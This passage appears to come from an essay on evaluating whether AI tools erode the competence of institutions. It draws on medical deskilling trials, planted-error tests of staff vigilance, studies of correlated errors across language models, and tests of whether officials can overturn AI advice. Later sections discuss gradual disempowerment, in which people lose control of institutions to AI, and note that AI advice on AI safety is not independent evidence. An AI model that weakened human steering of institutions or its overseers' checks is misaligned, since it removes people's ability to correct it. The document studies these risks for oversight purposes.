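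The Polish result has several other possible explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre, in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have been no busier, but their patients may have differed in ways that the adjustments for age and sex missed.

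The fall was also uneven, with about two thirds of it coming from the five women among the nineteen doctors. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call it hypothesis-generating.

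The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after people stop using the system. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough for a withdrawal test to detect a loss of skill.

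Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors whose first training included AI had better results in examinations they later performed, but the study included only six doctors.

Chatbots can take over much more of a task than a system that marks spots on a screen, and experiments with them give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants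 who used it to explain ideas gained most, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the differences between these groups may partly reflect differences that existed beforehand.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that in one of these experiments, which used fraction problems, people who had used AI solved fewer problems and skipped more than the control group once they lost access to it. The comparison was slightly unfair because the researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, and some people in the AI group may have passed that check by using the AI. A second experiment addressed this problem directly.

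Most of these participants were learning something new over minutes or weeks, so the results are more relevant to whether a ministry's new recruits may fail to acquire skills than to whether its senior staff might lose them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that studies of earlier technologies mostly point against deskilling. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a ministry's staff are losing their skills, but shouldn't rely on their assisted scores to rule it out. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's speed at solving logic puzzles with AI overstated their later speed without it.

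Even a real fall in unaided skill may be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and pay more attention to other tasks. They think this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs for times when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it.

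A ministry's economists could safely forget how to build a price model by hand if a few colleagues still knew how. The ministry should worry if test scores without AI fall below their old level, keep falling the longer people use the system, and don't recover within the time a real breakdown would allow.

### Planting errors

Switching the AI system off shows how well staff work when they know it is missing. More often, the system will be running but giving wrong advice. To test whether staff notice, an evaluator can insert errors into the advice and count how many they catch, much as with the altered policy papers.

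Doctors often miss such errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In one trial, wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained in how AI works and fails. Sánchez rates this evidence as weak because it comes from single studies or designs with known flaws.

The evaluator also needs to count how often staff reject sound advice, since someone who rejects all advice will catch every error. Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access must have ignored much of the useful advice GPT-4 could produce, or never obtained it.

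Let e be the share of the AI system's advice that is wrong, c the share of those errors that staff correct, and f the share of sound advice that they wrongly reject. If each wrongful rejection leads to a wrong decision, then:

Share of wrong decisions = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Checking reduces errors only if f is less than e × c / (1 − e), where e is the share of the system's advice that is wrong, c is the share of those errors that staff correct, and f is the share of sound advice that they wrongly reject. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and staff correct 60% of its errors, checking reduces errors only if they wrongly reject less than about 3% of its sound advice. Few offices know c or f, but a planted-error test measures both.

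The test can mislead if the evaluator plants too many errors or too few. If a fifth of the advice is wrong during the exercise, staff will become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in a normal week. If the evaluator plants only one error per hundred recommendations, planting fifty takes 5,000 recommendations, so small offices will have to pool their results. Ten planted errors are too few, because an office that catches eight of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

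The type of error also matters, because staff will notice a wheat price with an extra zero but may miss a forecast that relies on last year's export law. The best errors to plant are mistakes the system has made before, and the evaluator should withdraw them before anyone acts on them. It is a bad sign if staff catch errors of format and arithmetic but accept errors of judgement, or if they catch a smaller share of errors each year as the system becomes more reliable.

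### Correlated errors across institutions

Every office could pass both tests while the whole system becomes more fragile. Suppose each of ten wheat-importing countries misjudges the market and runs short of wheat one year in ten. If their errors are independent, five or more of them will run short in the same year about once in 600 years. If they all adopt one AI system that is wrong one year in twenty, each country makes half as many mistakes, but once every twenty years, on average, all ten run short together and none has wheat to lend.

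Error correlation also limits how much people gain by consulting several models. Suppose each of k forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances, each σ², and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρσ², divided by k²:

Variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent forecasts has a variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that k correlated ones are worth:

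n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) estimated ρ for three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model gave probabilities for the same 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, all of which had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

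For three models, n is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro gives a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd, and at 0.2, three people count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.2), or about 2.1, independent people. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.77 would count as only about 1.3 independent ones. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias the models share, and all three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

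The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and forecasters' errors can be correlated without anyone making a mistake. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted. To separate that part from shared mistakes, an evaluator would have to give people and models the same questions and measure how far each forecast departs from a good reference such as a market price.

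Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the forecasts the models later made, but both were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, a shift that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

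This is very weak evidence that AI has no influence. The test had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of that size about three times out of four. It also covered skilled forecasters in the first months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people consulted it regularly.

No one appears to have published error correlations for the leading 2026 models on forecasting questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting start-up Mantic, 2026) comes closest. It compares five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok 4 was the third most accurate, but removing it from the best combination reduced accuracy more than removing any other model. The paper measures how much the forecasts differed, not how strongly the errors were correlated, so its results can't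 be used in the formula.

On other kinds of task, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.46 among fifteen recent models on a mix of mathematics and general knowledge, and 0.38 on a harder test. At 0.46, the formula makes three models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones and all fifteen equivalent to about 2, although it is only a rough guide when answers are simply right or wrong. Using models from different developers instead of the same one helped only slightly, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46.

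Smaller models' errors may be more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked fifteen small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but a majority vote of fifteen models got 84% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

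An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, about two and a half times as many as expected from their correlations. The answer key could be wrong on some of the 17, but an evaluator should still count joint failures directly.

The evaluator would ask each ministry the same questions every year and compare the errors of those that use AI with the errors of those that don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a job market with real CVs, first with every firm using the same model and then with firms using different ones. An evaluator could rerun archived wheat purchases in the same way. It would be a sign of trouble if average accuracy rose but more ministries failed in the worst year.

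Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that everyone can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each has. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that some common objections to a single algorithm fail and the rest aren't decisive in general. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where one firm's mistake doesn't use up what another firm needs. But countries that make the same mistake about wheat then compete for the same grain.

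Feedback can stop a shared mistake from continuing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which AI agents at first made nearly the same choices. Whether they kept doing so depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. A ministry that sees prices jump can still change its plan if it has someone able to do so.

### Explaining and overturning a recommendation

An evaluator can test whether officials understand the advice they accept by interviewing them about recent cases without letting them consult the AI system. Because an official can memorise the system's explanation, it is better to change the facts of a case than only to ask for reasons. Suppose the system advised the wheat ministry to fill its silos at a cost of 10 million because there was an 80% chance of saving 50 million. The evaluator asks what the ministry should do if storage costs 25 million,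 and then if it costs 45 million. The expected saving is 40 million, so the ministry should still fill the silos at 25 million but not at 45 million. An official who can't work this out is only passing on the system's conclusion.

Officials' understanding is of little use if they can't act on it. In an exercise, the evaluator could give officials news that should reverse a recommendation, such as the closure of the main port, and time how long they take to change the purchase order. The result depends on whether anyone has the authority to stop the purchase, whether there is time before the order goes through, and whether another plan exists.

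Officials also have to be willing to overrule the system. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, commenting for the Science Media Centre, imagines an expert who overrules an AI system, turns out to be wrong and then has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the system may seem safer. An evaluator can check an office's rules and records for this pressure. It exists if only overruling the system requires a written justification, or if officials have faced inquiries for wrongly overruling it but not for wrongly following it.

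The share of recommendations that officials overturn is hard to interpret by itself, because an office that never overturns any may have an excellent system or a passive staff. Planting errors in some recommendations can show which. If officials overturn 2% of all recommendations but 70% of those with planted errors, they are using their judgement. If they overturn 2% of both, their checks do not distinguish faulty recommendations from sound ones.

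### Good decisions that people no longer steer

People might still lose control of an institution that passes all four tests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, while companies need workers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power, even if no AI system tries to seize control and every step looks like an improvement. Companies and states that keep people in roles where they are slower or more expensive than AI may lose to rivals that don't. People's losses of power can also reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the laws.

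Evaluators usually score decisions against an institution's own goals, so they can miss a loss of public control. A ministry could buy wheat at the best possible price every year and improve on every indicator of forecasting, analysis and speed, while voters gradually lose any say in how much to store or who gets it in a shortage.

One argument is that citizens don't need the skills that AI takes over, as long as they keep the power to set goals and dismiss those who fail to meet them. People have long steered institutions whose work they couldn't do themselves. Few members of parliament could set an interest rate, but they can change a central bank's goals and replace its governor. However, a central bank's staff are also citizens, who can leak a document, resign or refuse an order. Governments have to take that into account, and would have less reason to if they ran on AI.

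A more hopeful answer depends on progress in alignment. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people could ask them to watch for signs that humans were losing influence and suggest ways to prevent it. But the systems would do this only for whoever controlled them, and a company or government that was gaining power might not ask. Laws could require that certain decisions stay with people. The central disagreement is whether states would keep such laws when their rivals did not, and no experiment on today's institutions can settle it.

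An evaluator can at least check whether people's instructions still have an effect. Suppose parliament votes to double the grain reserve. The evaluator records when purchases change, by how much, and whether anyone outside the ministry can trace the reason for the change. Repeating this for many votes would show whether institutions are starting to carry out instructions more slowly or less faithfully. Governments also ignored parliaments before AI, so the evaluator needs a baseline from earlier years. If decisions score better every year while fewer instructions take effect, that would fit what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

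### Is a society that decides well only with AI more competent?

One position is that an institution that makes better decisions with AI has clearly improved, even if it now depends on AI, as with the ministry that got better forecasts from AI than its own staff could produce. Societies already depend on electricity, satellites and computers that most people couldn't replace. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. On this view, a health service that achieves this is better at its job even if its radiologists would now struggle without AI, and they shouldn't be judged by their unaided scores.

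The opposite position is that such a society's competence is not its own. An AI system can supply both the judgement and the means of noticing that the judgement is wrong, whereas electricity doesn't tell a surgeon where to cut. A few companies supply the leading models and can change or withdraw them. Tucker notes that a biased, unsupervised system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

A society that decides well only with AI is still more competent if it would notice a failure and could switch to something adequate before serious harm occurred. Hospitals meet this standard for electricity. They depend on it, but they notice at once when it fails, and they keep generators and test them. The backup for AI could be a small team that keeps its skills, or a different AI system whose errors have a low correlation with the first one's. How good the backup has to be, and how quickly it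 must be ready, depends on the decision. A ministry that buys wheat once a month could take two weeks to assemble a team of forecasters, while an emergency call centre would need a replacement within minutes.

This answer doesn't work for decisions about AI itself. If a government has to judge whether its most capable AI systems are safe to keep using, advice from those systems isn't independent evidence, and advice from a second system that shares their errors is little better. For that decision, the most important part of competence is what people can find out and do without those systems.
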